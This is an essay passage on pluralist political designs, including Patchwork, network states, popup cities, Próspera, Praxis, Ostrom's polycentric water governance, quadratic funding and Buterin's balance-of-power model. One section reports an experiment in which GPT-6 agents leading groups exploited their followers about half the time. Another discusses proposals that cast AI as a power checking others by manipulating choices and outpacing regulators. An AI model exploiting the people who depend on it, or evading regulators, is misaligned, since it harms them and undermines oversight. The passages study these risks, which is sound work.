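Yarvin knows that his realms could merge into one state, fall under the strongest of them, or split into two camps and fight for control of the world, but he still wants no permanent body above them. Delegates from the realms would meet now and then to agree on rules for the atmosphere, the oceans and orbital space, and a minority that lost the vote would have to comply. He does not say who would enforce the decision. The three towns could vote to stop the tannery's pollution, but nobody would have the power to close the tannery if Upper Town ignored the result.

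Yarvin relies on deterrence to prevent conquest. He grants that a realm would attack if attacking were profitable. But he argues that owners who care only about money can see that war usually costs more than it brings in, and that an aggressor would face retaliation and lose its frightened customers. The realms could then disarm step by step until their armies became police forces. Yarvin thinks irrational behaviour explains many of the profitable wars of the past. He says Czechoslovakia, Poland and France were easy targets for Hitler because they counted on British help.

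Deterrence requires someone who is willing to retaliate. Once a large realm has seized a small one, the victim can no longer retaliate, and each of the thousands of other realms would be tempted to leave the war to the rest, since it would have to pay to fight for benefits they would all share. Yarvin notices this temptation when he discusses attacks from outside the Patchwork, but merely asserts that the loss of reputation would outweigh it. He also wants no standing alliances between realms, although small states have often relied on them for protection.

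He names the chartered companies of the colonial era as the closest historical precedent for a realm, though he notes that each held its charter from a sovereign. The best known of them, the English East India Company, has a discouraging record. It had shareholders and its own army, and from the 1750s it conquered much of India and collected the land tax there. The conquests brought heavy debts as well as revenue, yet the shareholders did not stop them. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858.

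A realm could also expand without fighting, by buying its neighbours' shares. Yarvin wants to block mergers, and suggests that each realm promise its residents to stay independently owned. But if the shareholders are anonymous, residents cannot tell whether the same family owns both their realm and the ten they might move to. A single owner could buy the whole Patchwork, and so create Bostrom's singleton, without any change to the map.

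Yarvin seems to have lost interest in such safeguards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander argues that Yarvin's early posts were interesting because he admitted the horrors of twentieth-century dictatorship and looked for a new kind of autocracy without them. Alexander thinks Yarvin later came to support the sort of populist strongman he had once warned against.

### From an online community to a state

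Yarvin doesn't explain how to get from today's states to his realms. Patri Friedman, who promotes floating settlements at sea, addresses that question in a 2009 essay that Cave Complex also reprints. He describes government as an industry with too little competition. All the land is taken, so a newcomer has to win a war, an election or a revolution, and customers find it hard to switch. He tells fellow libertarians to stop arguing about policies and to make it easier to start new countries. Like Nozick, he thinks nobody can know in advance which institutions are best, so people have to try many of them.

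In *The Network State* (2022), the American technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes starting a society without land. Founders would first gather an online community around a moral idea and teach it to act together. The members would then pool their money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns in many countries, and stay connected through the internet. Once the community had enough people, income and land, it would seek diplomatic recognition from existing states.

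In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quotes Srinivasan's example of a community that rejects sugar, which shows how narrow the idea can be. Its members would start with an online campaign against official dietary advice, buy apartment buildings and gyms together, and keep processed food out of them.

Because land and recognition come late, the idea is easy to try and to abandon. A member who tires of the sugar ban can move out, and the law of the surrounding country protects them while they stay. But that law also binds the community, which has no legal power of its own until the last step, when existing states recognise it. They have little reason to do so. The state that owns the land would lose taxes and control by recognising a new country there, and other states have no right to give the land away.

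### Tribes and zones

Buterin separates two aims that Srinivasan combines. He uses "tribe" for a group that experiments with culture, meaning everything from food to how people work, learn and settle quarrels, and "zone" for a territory where the government allows different rules.

Buterin thinks tribes are necessary because individual choice does not produce much variety. One person cannot create clean air or a neighbourhood with little technology, and companies try to please as many customers as they can, so people who choose one product at a time end up with the same products everywhere. A tribe that wants to live differently needs a permanent place, or hub. A hub can be as small as the tribe likes if it is inside a city, but he considers 100 people too few for one outside. His model for that kind is Longyearbyen in the Arctic, whose 2,600 people support about ten restaurants, a school,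 a hospital and an airport.

Buterin expects most new legal experiments to happen in zones, because governments almost never give up sovereignty but may lend out some of their powers for a share of the proceeds. Bhutan is building one such zone, Gelephu Mindfulness City, on its border with India. Its government hopes to attract foreign business there while preserving the culture of the rest of the country. Buterin predicts that tribes and zones will mostly remain separate organisations, since people who are good at building a community are seldom constitutional lawyers. A country could admit a whole tribe by approving it and letting it submit a list of 100 to 1,000 names.

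One of the rules he wants a zone to test is compulsory liability insurance, which the economist Robin Hanson favours. A business may do what it likes if it finds an insurer who will pay for any harm. If Upper Town's tanners had needed such insurance, the insurer would have charged them at least 150 coins a year to cover the damage they did. Tanning earned them only 100, so they would have stopped without anyone having to write regulations about tanning. But a court still has to measure the damage and make the insurer pay, so it needs authority over both towns. The method also fails if the harm could be larger than any insurer's funds.

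A tribe needs little more than freedom of association, which liberal states already grant, and a zone has only the powers that a state delegates to it. Buterin's proposal would therefore add variety to a world of states without replacing it. He does not expect that most people will ever live in a tribe or a zone.

### Popup cities

Buterin tried out the cultural half himself in 2023 with Zuzalu, a two-month "popup city" in Montenegro. He brought together about 200 people from groups interested in Ethereum, longer lifespans, rationalism and AI. He found that 200 people were enough for several subcultures to form, and that two months felt like ordinary life, whereas a week would have felt like a holiday. Zuzalu led to many imitations. Buterin has heard that one organiser, Edge City, now brings in more than it spends.

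The imitations also disappointed Buterin because they tended to become shorter, narrower and more generic over time, until they were close to being conferences or shared offices. Short rentals were expensive, decorations were often paper and cardboard, and it was hard to involve local people except as landlords and shopkeepers. The organisers also often dropped two of the movement's original aims, new forms of government and legal autonomy. He thinks this made sense for such short events, because few laws matter much to people who will leave in thirty days, and anyone who dislikes how a popup is run can start another. This happened when Vitalia, a gathering devoted to longevity, split in two.

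Buterin founded Zuzalu, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate its successors' failings, but he offers impressions rather than a count. *Nodes Digest #17*, an NS Nodes newsletter sympathetic to the movement, reports that muShanghai drew 800 people for 28 days in 2026. That is four times as many people as Zuzalu for about half as long, so popups have not all become smaller. The same issue describes what it calls the first empirical study of how local people see popup cities, which came three years after Zuzalu.

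Popups come close to Nozick's imagined worlds, because hardly anybody in a popup has a house, a local job or a child at school to leave behind. They have shown that a few hundred like-minded strangers will pay to live together for a month or two. Residents don't have to decide how to support people who grow old or fall ill, or what to teach the children of members who disagree.

### Próspera and Honduras

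Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has gone furthest with the legal half. A 2013 law allowed private organisers to run zones with their own regulations, taxes and civil courts, though Honduran criminal law still applied. Buterin put the population at about 100 in 2025. He liked the buildings and noticed that Hondurans held senior posts, but the only thing within walking distance of where he stayed was one restaurant. Próspera also uses the insurance rule, but the zone itself runs the only insurer so far, so nobody can yet say whether competing insurers would set better rules than a government.

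Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and won the presidency in 2021, and Congress repealed the law unanimously the following April. Próspera's company said that Honduras had guaranteed it fifty years of legal stability. It brought a claim before the World Bank's centre for investment disputes for about 10.8 billion dollars, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output. In 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The next president, Nasry Asfura, has been friendlier. NS Nodes reports that he visited Próspera's stand at a tourism forum in 2026, the first public contact between a sitting president and the zone since Castro's open hostility. The newsletter treats this as a clear political shift, though the visit did not restore the law.

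The dispute is about whether one government may bind its successors. Investors will hesitate to build a town if its rules may change after every election. But Honduras votes every four years, so a fifty-year guarantee prevents about twelve elected governments from changing the rules. Buterin suggests a compromise in which a country could not abolish a zone overnight, but each new government could moderately expand or reduce the zone's privileges. He also suggests that zones ask their neighbours what they want before a political backlash begins.

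Próspera's people could have left, but leaving would not have saved what they had built. The company instead turned to a tribunal that many states had created by treaty. A small jurisdiction in conflict with a large one thus sought the kind of common authority that Yarvin wanted to do without.

### Praxis in Uruguay

Praxis nominally has far more members than Próspera, but it has no town. According to *Praxis (proposed city)*, Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded the company in 2019, describe it as an "internet-native nation", and planned a city of 10,000 people on the Mediterranean. Buterin followed its progress and saw mostly parties in expensive American cities. *Quieren construir en Uruguay una ciudad del futuro* (2026), a New York Times report in Diario de Yucatán, recounts that the founders later decided the Mediterranean was too close to active wars, and said they had considered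 buying Greenland until they met public opposition.

In September 2026 Praxis signed an agreement to build in Uruguay. *Las empresas tecnológicas del mundo miran a la ciudad del futuro* (Bubola, 2026) places the site inside +Colonia, a development in Colonia del Sacramento, across the water from Buenos Aires. +Colonia's Argentine developer, Eduardo Bastitta, told El País that Uruguay offers stability (*Praxis, la reunión de Brown con Orsi*, 2026).

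Far fewer people have committed to moving than the company claims as citizens. In January 2026 it claimed 151,068 citizens from 80 countries. By September more than 2,500 people had committed to moving, less than 2 per cent of the January total, according to the company's own figures in Fidanza's *Yamandú Orsi confirma que se reunirá con el CEO de Praxis*. Pérez (2026), in *“Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales”*, doubts whether anyone knows how many citizens there are.

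Even people who promise to move may stay at home. Friedman's essay mentions the Free State Project, which wanted 20,000 libertarians to settle in New Hampshire. When he wrote, 9,000 had signed up and 700 of them, or about 8 per cent, had moved. If Praxis did no better, about 200 of the 2,500 people who promised to move to Colonia would go, as many as came to Zuzalu. The comparison is rough, because most of those who signed up for the Free State Project had promised to move only once 20,000 had signed.

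Funding is also uncertain. COIN TURK, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted a statement from Praxis announcing 525 million dollars in funding, but questioned whether Brown could secure that much. Pérez reports that the billion dollars announced for Uruguay is a projection and that nobody has committed to investing it. The investor Peter Thiel declined to invest directly in Praxis because he doubted that it could carry out the project.

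Praxis accepts that Uruguayan law will apply to its settlement. This is a large concession for a group that calls itself a nation and once considered buying Greenland, and it makes the project more like a housing development. Specialists consulted by Barrios (2026) in *Proyecto Praxis abre interrogantes sobre soberanía, privilegios y desarrollo tecnológico en Uruguay* still raise concerns about sovereignty and special privileges, doubt that the country will benefit, and ask for more information about how the settlement would work. The headline of Pérez's article describes a "nation" of people with "European-Western standards of beauty", which also raises concerns about who would be welcome. Uruguay's courts would decide, under Uruguayan law, how far a private settlement may choose its residents on such grounds.

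### Freedom cities

In the United States, the idea has the support of President Donald Trump, who as a candidate in March 2023 proposed a contest for charters to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobby group with links to Próspera, was working on legislation that would free such cities from some federal regulations. The plan has not yet produced a city with results to study.

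Even if Congress approved them, it could later withdraw their exemptions, as Honduras did with Próspera's. Friedman had a similar doubt about New Hampshire, since most of the taxes and restrictions that libertarians object to are federal. The backers of California Forever, a planned city, ask for much less. They want to build walkable streets and cheaper housing, and Buterin observes that city-level powers are enough for this and often easy to obtain.

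### An escape from the voters?

Critics call these projects havens for billionaires, a new form of colonialism, or places where a lack of regulation will end in disaster. Some founders have said they want to escape democratic control, so critics have reason to suspect this motive. Yarvin would give the residents of a realm no vote on how it is run. Friedman wrote that democracy suits libertarians badly because surveys found that at most 16 per cent of people share their beliefs, so they will keep losing elections.

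A pluralist cannot object on the basis of that motive alone. The farmers of Middle Town would also lose a vote on the day of rest in a larger republic, and that is the usual argument for letting them govern themselves. The objection is stronger if the people who leave make those who stay worse off. Suppose some rich Hondurans who pay 100 coins in tax move to a zone that collects only 50 from them. If the zone passes on 12 per cent of its revenue, as Próspera does, the country receives 6 coins instead of 100. If the same people had come from abroad and would otherwise have stayed there, the country would gain 6. The 12 per cent is therefore little guide to whether Honduras benefits unless we also know where the residents come from and what they would have done without the zone.

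Buterin replies to the critics that a small experiment is the safest thing a wealthy radical can do. The founders bear the inconvenience of living far from everyone else, people join only if they want to, and a bad idea fails early and on a small scale. He is much more afraid of technology leaders who take over a national government and try out their ideas on everybody. In his experience, people who start building zones or tribes become less interested in seizing the state.

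His reply is convincing for Zuzalu, which could harm few people besides its guests. The claim about substitutes is weaker. If Alexander is right, Yarvin moved in the opposite direction, from planning thousands of small states to supporting a strongman in a large one. The campaign for freedom cities combines both strategies, because its backers need influence in Washington to get their zones.

### Who protects a start-up society

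Popup cities and zones can manage with a few hundred people because a host state provides the rest, including defence and stability. Zuzalu relied on Montenegro for its defence, and Praxis is going to Uruguay partly for the country's existing stability. The trials have tested whether founders can attract people, money and a friendly government, with good results for short stays and poor ones so far for permanent towns. They cannot test the parts of Patchwork on which its safety depends. No company involved has had to dismiss a manager who commanded an army, and no zone has had a neighbouring rival that wanted its land.

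Liberland, a self-declared country on the Danube, comes closer than the others to claiming real sovereignty. Its founders chose a small piece of land that neither Croatia nor Serbia claims. Buterin points out that such unclaimed land is rare and that living on it doesn't guarantee safety. A new country still needs its neighbours' consent or its own army.

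## Shared decisions without a single ruler

A community that has secured its land still shares rivers, roads and air with its neighbours. Alexander would leave these to UniGov, while Yarvin would leave them to occasional meetings whose decisions nobody enforces. Another approach is to set up a separate body for each shared problem, just large enough to deal with it, with no body in charge of the others. The three towns might have one board for the river, another for the road that joins two of them, and a hospital that all three pay for.

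### Many centres of decision

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, called this kind of arrangement polycentric in 1961. They were writing about American cities, where dozens of councils, water companies and police departments worked side by side. Reformers considered this chaotic and wanted to merge them into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that formally independent bodies can still work together, through competition, contracts or some central means of settling disputes. Whether they do so in a particular city is an empirical question.

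In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), Elinor Ostrom describes a study of policing in 80 metropolitan areas. She and her colleagues found that police departments rarely duplicated one another's work. The most efficient departments got more out of the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. But areas did better when only a few organisations ran their crime laboratories and radio systems. A patrol officer needs to know the neighbourhood, while a laboratory needs costly equipment that a small town would seldom use. So a town can run its own patrols, buy laboratory work from a larger neighbour, and change supplier if the work is poor.

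Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, are hard to manage because it is difficult to keep people from using them, and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. The usual advice was to divide them among private owners or put a government in charge. Ostrom's first big case, in California, followed neither approach.

### The water under Los Angeles

*Public Entrepreneurship* (Ostrom, 1965) is a study of West Basin, a body of underground water along the coast of Los Angeles County. Cities, oil companies and private water companies pumped so much from it that seawater seeped in and spoiled wells near the shore. A user who pumped less would only have left more for the others, so nobody had a reason to cut back alone.

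In 1945 the main users formed an association, which had no power over them but gave them a place to meet and share what they knew. Nobody would pump less without another source of water, so they looked for one first and proposed a public district to import water from the Colorado River. Leaders of the inland towns objected that their towns had no shortage and should not pay to rescue the beach towns. The worst-affected areas went ahead with a smaller district in 1947, and within two years the inland towns asked to join.

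Also in 1945, two water companies and a city sued the other users to have a court limit how much each could pump. The court's expert reported in 1952 that the basin could safely supply 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The users were taking 90,000, and most of the large ones rejected a cut of two-thirds. After three years of bargaining, 46 users who did over 75 per cent of the pumping agreed to reduce it by a quarter. Those who found this hard could buy part of another user's quota. One large producer refused to sign and pumped more than before. In 1961 the court set limits for 99 parties, including the one that had refused, and a higher court rejected its appeal.

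While the lawsuit continued, the users also looked for a way to keep the seawater out. At their request, the county tested whether fresh water injected into a well would form an underground mound that blocked seawater. It did, and in 1951 the state provided 750,000 dollars for a trial with a row of wells along one mile of coast, which had also succeeded by the end of 1953. A barrier was needed because the pumping cuts that began in 1955 slowed the seawater but did not stop it. Building one along the whole western shore would cost about 5 million dollars, plus the water. Many water companies wanted to fund it with a tax on land, while many cities wanted a tax on pumping. Eventually, landowners paid for construction and pumpers paid for the water. By then the users also understood that much of their supply flowed in from neighboring Central Basin, so the two basins formed a joint replenishment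 district in 1959.

Blomquist (1994), in *The Local Groundwater Economy in Los Angeles County, California*, explains why a new district was needed. The existing water districts followed the borders of towns, which had little to do with where the water flowed, and they generally had no power to tax pumping. But they were good at buying imported water, so the new district bought it through them. The new district, which had a staff of three, also bought recycled water from the sanitation districts and had the county's public works department run the injection wells.

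The system still works. According to the Water Replenishment District's *Engineering Survey and Report* (2026), pumping from the two basins peaked at a combined 353,500 acre-feet a year, about twice the natural replenishment. The courts now allow about 282,000, and users took 213,000 in the year to September 2025. Pumping still exceeds natural replenishment, so the district tops up the basins, now mainly with recycled water, and charges pumpers 480 dollars per acre-foot. Its staff first projected 521 dollars, but the figure came down over several rounds of meetings with an advisory committee.

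West Basin is an unusually successful case. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap counted only 31 Californian basins where users had gone to court to settle everyone's rights. Landowners could pump without limit in 309 others, and another 105 had weak plans. Agreement costs more in large basins with many users, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to manage the atmosphere the same way. Ostrom concluded that even West Basin's users had reached their physical goals at a higher cost than necessary, because the rules didn't make pumpers pay the full cost they imposed on others.

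The users also relied on a higher authority. California's courts bound the producer that refused to sign, and its legislature created the legal form for the new district. Several bodies shared the management of the water, but all of them worked inside a state that could use force.

From many such cases, Ostrom drew eight principles that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tend to follow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them and applies them to shared data, computing power and AI models:

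- clear boundaries around the resource and the people who may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who answer to the users;
- penalties in proportion to the offence;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
- outside governments that let the users organise themselves;
- several layers of organisation where the resource is part of a larger system.

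The condition about outside governments is awkward for a pluralist, because it makes self-government depend on the restraint of somebody stronger.

### Plurality

The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want institutions that adapt to people's changing attachments, a programme they call Plurality. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) says he thinks groups matter in their own right and overlap. He rejects both the view that society consists of separate individuals and the view that it is one whole, such as a nation. Each person on Alexander's islands lives in one community, but under Plurality a farmer in Middle Town might also belong to a fishing club with members from Lower Town and to a traders' association that includes the tanners.

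Weyl would let each group run the matters that mainly concern its own members, under common rules that favour no group. Lebanon and Northern Ireland already share power between religious groups, but Weyl wants the list of recognised groups to change as new ones become important. He also wants groups to be accountable to their members, which rules out Yarvin's realms and many of Kukathas's communities.

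His most distinctive principle is that support from people who seldom agree should count for more than the same amount of support from people who always agree. One reason is statistical. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bridge is safe, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all repeat the opinion of one preacher, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, so their 101 votes are no more reliable than one. This argument is good for questions of fact, but weaker when the towns disagree because they want different things.

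### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding, which Weyl developed with Buterin and the economist Zoë Hitzig, applies similar ideas to money. People give what they like to a project, and a common fund adds a subsidy. If the contributions are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If 100 people give 1 coin each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project receives 100², or 10,000 coins, of which the fund supplies 9,900. If one person gives 100 coins, the square root is 10, and the project receives 10², or 100 coins, with no subsidy.

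The formula addresses the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 people would benefit equally from a bridge. Without a subsidy, somebody who gives a coin enjoys only a hundredth of what it buys, so most people leave the giving to others. Under the formula, once everybody has given 1 coin, a small additional gift from any one person raises the total by about 100 times that amount. Each donor then compares one coin of their own with a hundredth of what 100 coins will buy, which is the same comparison the whole group would make if it decided together.

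This also works when people benefit unequally. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the donations, an extra coin from a person who has given *c* brings the project *S*/√*c* coins. That person stops giving when one more coin of funding would bring them a benefit of only √*c*/*S*. These benefits add up to exactly 1 across all donors, so the project stops growing when its last coin brings the group one coin's worth of benefit. The argument assumes that the fund never runs out and that donors ignore the taxes they pay towards it. A real fund has a limited budget and has to shrink the subsidies when they would exceed it.

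Collusion breaks the scheme. A man with 100 coins and a worthless project can invent 100 donors who each give it 1 coin. He collects 10,000 coins, a profit of 9,900. Checking identities would stop him, but not ten real friends who agree to give 10 coins each to a project they own together. They put in 100 coins and receive 1,000.

Weyl describes a fix that Buterin proposed in 2019. Multiplying out the square shows that a project receives the contributions themselves plus an extra amount for every pair of donors. With 100 donors of 1 coin each, there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds 2 coins, which makes up the 9,900. Buterin would reduce the amount for pairs who seem close to each other, which the fund might infer from how often they support the same projects. Suppose the fund adds nothing for two donors from the same town and the full 2 coins for two donors from different towns. A project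 with 100 donors from Middle Town then receives only their 100 coins. A project with 50 donors from Middle Town and 50 from Lower Town has 2,500 mixed pairs, so it receives 5,100 coins.

Weyl argues that this is fair to close communities, because people who care about one another are less inclined to free-ride and so need less subsidy. That may be true of a village, but people who have never met can also support the same projects for years. The discount also rewards donors for hiding their ties. If the man with 100 invented donors can make half of them look like farmers and half like fishermen, he still collects 5,100 coins.

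Weyl takes this objection seriously but replies that groups would also have a reason to display their ties, because a group that shows it is strong and united would get to run more of its own affairs. This might restrain a church or a trade union, but not swindlers, who have no affairs to run. The fund would also have to know a lot about who is close to whom. Weyl hopes that cryptography and decentralised methods can prevent any single body from holding this information, but he admits that people may not trust rules they can't understand.

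Agreement between divided groups can also harm people outside them. Fifty farmers and fifty tanners might win a large subsidy for a dam that ruins Lower Town's fishing, because the formula counts what supporters give but not what opponents lose. Quadratic voting, a related method, lets people vote against a proposal as well as for it.

### An experiment with AI agents

Both the Ostroms and Weyl rely on people to maintain several centres of power. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested whether AI agents would do the same. In its game, an agent on its own loses 1 per round, while agents in a group split that loss equally. The group's leader, called its centre, makes the decisions, and every other member loses a further 0.6 per round by giving up control. Joining a group of two is therefore worse for a follower than staying alone, with a loss of 1.1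 per round (0.5 plus 0.6). Joining a group of three is slightly better than staying alone, with a loss of about 0.93 (0.33 plus 0.6).

The centre can also exploit followers by taking 0.4 per round from each. Followers can leave only at the end of a five-round period, and the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every round. Exploiting one follower for a period gains the centre about 1.96 on average. If the follower then leaves for good, the centre has to bear a larger share of the group's costs. In a group of seven, it loses about 2.26 this way over the rest of the game, which is more than it gained. In a group of eight, it loses only 1.70, so exploitation is profitable. Because the centre loses less from a departure when the group is larger, the threat of exit deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents who all wanted this protection would need at least five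 groups.

The researchers ran ten simulations of 20 periods, each with 30 agents that were all copies of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Five began with all the agents under one centre and five with every agent on its own. Exploited followers always found out and had to leave at the end of the period, but they might later get a chance to return.

Several centres emerged in all ten simulations, whether or not they began with just one. Groups grew, sometimes to 14 members, but followers left when centres exploited them, and new groups kept forming. After the first period, centres exploited followers 53 per cent of the time in the simulations that began with one centre and 42 per cent in the others. Centres took almost all the gains from cooperation. In the simulations that began with one centre, followers as a whole ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone.

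Mukhopadhyay and colleagues called a period polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members, and 117 of the 200 periods met this test. The test is easy to pass because most agents could be outside such groups. Agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of that size.

GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, responded to the same situations. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, but Sol began new exploitation in 42 per cent of the situations and Luna in 32 per cent. Where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations focused on the harm from losing members, and Sol's on how soon others would replace them. A threat to leave does lose most of its force when a leader can easily find new followers. Much the same is true for residents of a popular city or users of a popular platform, who are also easy to replace.

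No people took part in the experiment, so the comparison with human behaviour relies on earlier studies. In one of them, Chilean fishers often formed a single large group when monitoring was cheap, and many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. The conditions were also harsh for the AI agents, which were instructed to maximise their own payoff and could neither talk to one another nor learn whom a centre had exploited. Ostrom reports that people in laboratory experiments also overuse a shared resource when they are isolated and anonymous, and do better once they can talk. The water users of West Basin had regular meetings and an official who published how much each of them pumped. The experiment is therefore good evidence that having several centres doesn't by itself protect the people under them, but only weak evidence about what AI agents would do with better institutions.

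### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would model such institutions on the American constitution. They argue that some AI systems already act as centres of power because they decide who gets a loan or a job interview and influence what people read. In their view, the law should therefore treat these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights.

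Each actor should be able to check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, states can ban it or require an off switch, and businesses can limit its abilities or the data it learns from. The proposal divides these powers between two levels, as a federation does. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and any authority given to AI would expire unless somebody renewed it. Central bodies could demand documents from AI companies and keep AI out of certain decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Governments would also run some AI of their own so that they don't depend on companies.

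The comparison with a constitution is weakest for AI's own role. A parliament checks a president by refusing money or overriding a veto. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples of AI checking the other actors include manipulating people's choices and moving too fast for regulators, which are dangers that nobody would write into a constitution. It is also doubtful that AI is a separate actor while a company owns it and can retrain it at will, so the company's control over its own AI may not count as a check.

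If a town council, a national regulator and the company it regulates all consult the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake, like the 101 voters who follow one preacher. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that a system can formally have many centres that behave in much the same way. A federal design for AI would therefore need different models as well as different offices.

### Slow decisions and unclear responsibility

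Sixteen years passed between the West Basin lawsuit and the final judgment, and the seawater kept advancing. The water users could tolerate the delay because the seawater moved slowly and they had water from elsewhere. They also made their first cuts in pumping six years before the judgment, without waiting for full agreement. But an AI system can change more in one year than an aquifer does in twenty. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would let power move to the centre temporarily when AI endangers the whole system. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall, and want the central bodies to be small and powerful. Somebody would then have to make sure that those bodies gave the extra power back.

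When several bodies share a task, it can be hard to tell who is to blame for a failure. If recycled water made people in Los Angeles ill, they might blame the sanitation district that treated it, the replenishment district that bought it, the county department that put it into the ground, or the state officials who approved it. Contracts help, because they record what each body promised to do. Responsibility is less clear when AI is involved. Suppose a hospital denies treatment to a patient on the advice of an AI system that the town council allowed and a national body inspected. The law could make the hospital pay, or a common insurance fund could compensate the patient without finding anyone at fault. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention both options but leave the choice to later work.

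### When one defector is enough

The West Basin agreement was worth having even though some users stayed out. The producer that refused to sign harmed its neighbours, but the condition of an aquifer depends on the total pumped, and most users cooperated. Between 1955 and 1961 those who had signed pumped less than 60,000 acre-feet a year, and total pumping stayed at 64,000 to 67,000, well below the earlier 90,000.

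A flood wall is different because if each of the three towns maintains one stretch and Upper Town lets its stretch collapse, the river comes in however well the others have built. The risk of such a failure grows with the number of communities. Suppose 100 communities each keep a deadly virus in a laboratory, and each has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a leak for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks that year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

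People cannot escape a pandemic by moving away, and subsidies work only on those who want the money. Polycentric governance can still reduce the damage. Two towns that distrust the third can build a second wall behind the first, and overlapping inspectors may notice what one of them missed. If no second wall is possible, someone has to be able to compel the last community to cooperate.

Such compulsion can be narrow. The West Basin judgment limited how much water each party could pump and did not touch the towns' schools, churches or taxes. But the judges belonged to a state that already had police and an army, and the producer that had refused to sign accepted that state's authority after losing its appeal. A government that refuses to let inspectors into its laboratories can usually ignore a foreign court.

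## What keeps one power from outgrowing the rest

A foreign court can compel a government only if the states behind the court are stronger than that government. Power is already very unequal, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but the other powers could still stop any single power if they acted together. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent.

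This balance can disappear even if no town attacks another or breaks a rule. If the three towns start out equal, and Upper Town grows by 3 per cent a year while the others grow by 2 per cent, Upper Town will be stronger than the other two combined after about 71 years.

### Why leaders have not simply pulled away

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Vitalik Buterin asks what has so far kept one power from outgrowing the rest. He fears big companies, big governments and big mobs, and wants to keep the benefits of all three without letting any dominate.

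Returns to scale favour the leader. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, because designing a product costs the same whether the designer sells a thousand copies or a million. In Buterin's example, a leader that starts with twice its rival's resources has 2.02 times as much a year later. If nothing offset this advantage, the gap would widen every year until the leader dominated everyone.

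Buterin thinks two things have held back whoever is ahead. Large organisations are inefficient, because their departments work against one another and news travels slowly from the edges to the centre. Knowledge also spreads, as employees take what they know to a competitor, engineers take a rival's product apart to see how it works, and poor countries copy the methods of rich ones.

The essay doesn't measure these forces, so we can't tell from it how close they are to balancing. They seem to have balanced often in the past, since most great empires and companies eventually lost their lead, though some dominated their neighbours for centuries first.

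### A toy model of a lead

A toy model makes the argument exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let *R* be the leader's strength divided by its rival's. In each period, returns to scale multiply *R* by 1 + *s*. Diffusion then removes a share *d* of the leader's excess over 1:

*R*(next) = 1 + (1 − *d*) × (*R*(1 + *s*) − 1)

With *s* at 1 per cent and *d* at 5 per cent, a leader that starts twice as strong first rises to 2.02. Diffusion then cuts its excess from 1.02 to 0.969, so it ends the period at 1.969. The lead keeps shrinking until *R* is about 1.23, where the two forces cancel out.

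If (1 − *d*)(1 + *s*) is below 1, the lead *R* settles at *d* / [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 + *s*)]. Otherwise it grows without limit. The inefficiency of large organisations helps limit the lead by lowering *s*.

| Advantage of scale (*s*) | Diffusion (*d*) | Where the lead settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.96 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.5% | nowhere: it grows without limit |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |
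| 6% | 5% | nowhere: it grows without limit |

A bounded lead can still be unsafe, because a leader a hundred times as strong as its rival can do as it likes. Small changes in diffusion matter most near the threshold. Cutting diffusion from 5 to 2 per cent raises the final lead from 1.23 to 1.96, but cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent raises the lead to 100.

Even a lead that can grow without limit may take a long time to become dangerous. With diffusion at 0.5 per cent, a leader that starts out twice as strong needs about 260 periods to become ten times as strong. If a period is a year, something else will probably disrupt the process first, but if it is a month, this takes about 22 years.

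The model gives the leader the same advantage however large the lead is. It may be more realistic to let the advantage grow by about 1 per cent with every doubling, to 1 per cent for a leader twice as strong, 2 per cent for one four times as strong and 5 per cent for one 32 times as strong. With diffusion at 5 per cent, a lead of less than about 32 times shrinks away, and a larger one grows without limit. With diffusion at 2 per cent, the threshold is only about 2.1 times. In this version, a plural world could look stable for generations before one power's lead passed the threshold and kept growing.

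Both versions leave out alliances, wars and luck, and they measure strength by a single number. But they do show that whether one power outgrows the rest depends both on how much technology favours large organisations and on how fast everyone else can copy them.

### What automation changes

Buterin argues that automation weakens both of the forces that held leaders back. An organisation that replaces most of its staff with machines has fewer people to supervise and fewer quarrels to settle, so it can grow larger before it becomes hard to manage, which raises *s* in the model. It also has fewer employees who might leave and take their knowledge with them, which lowers *d*.

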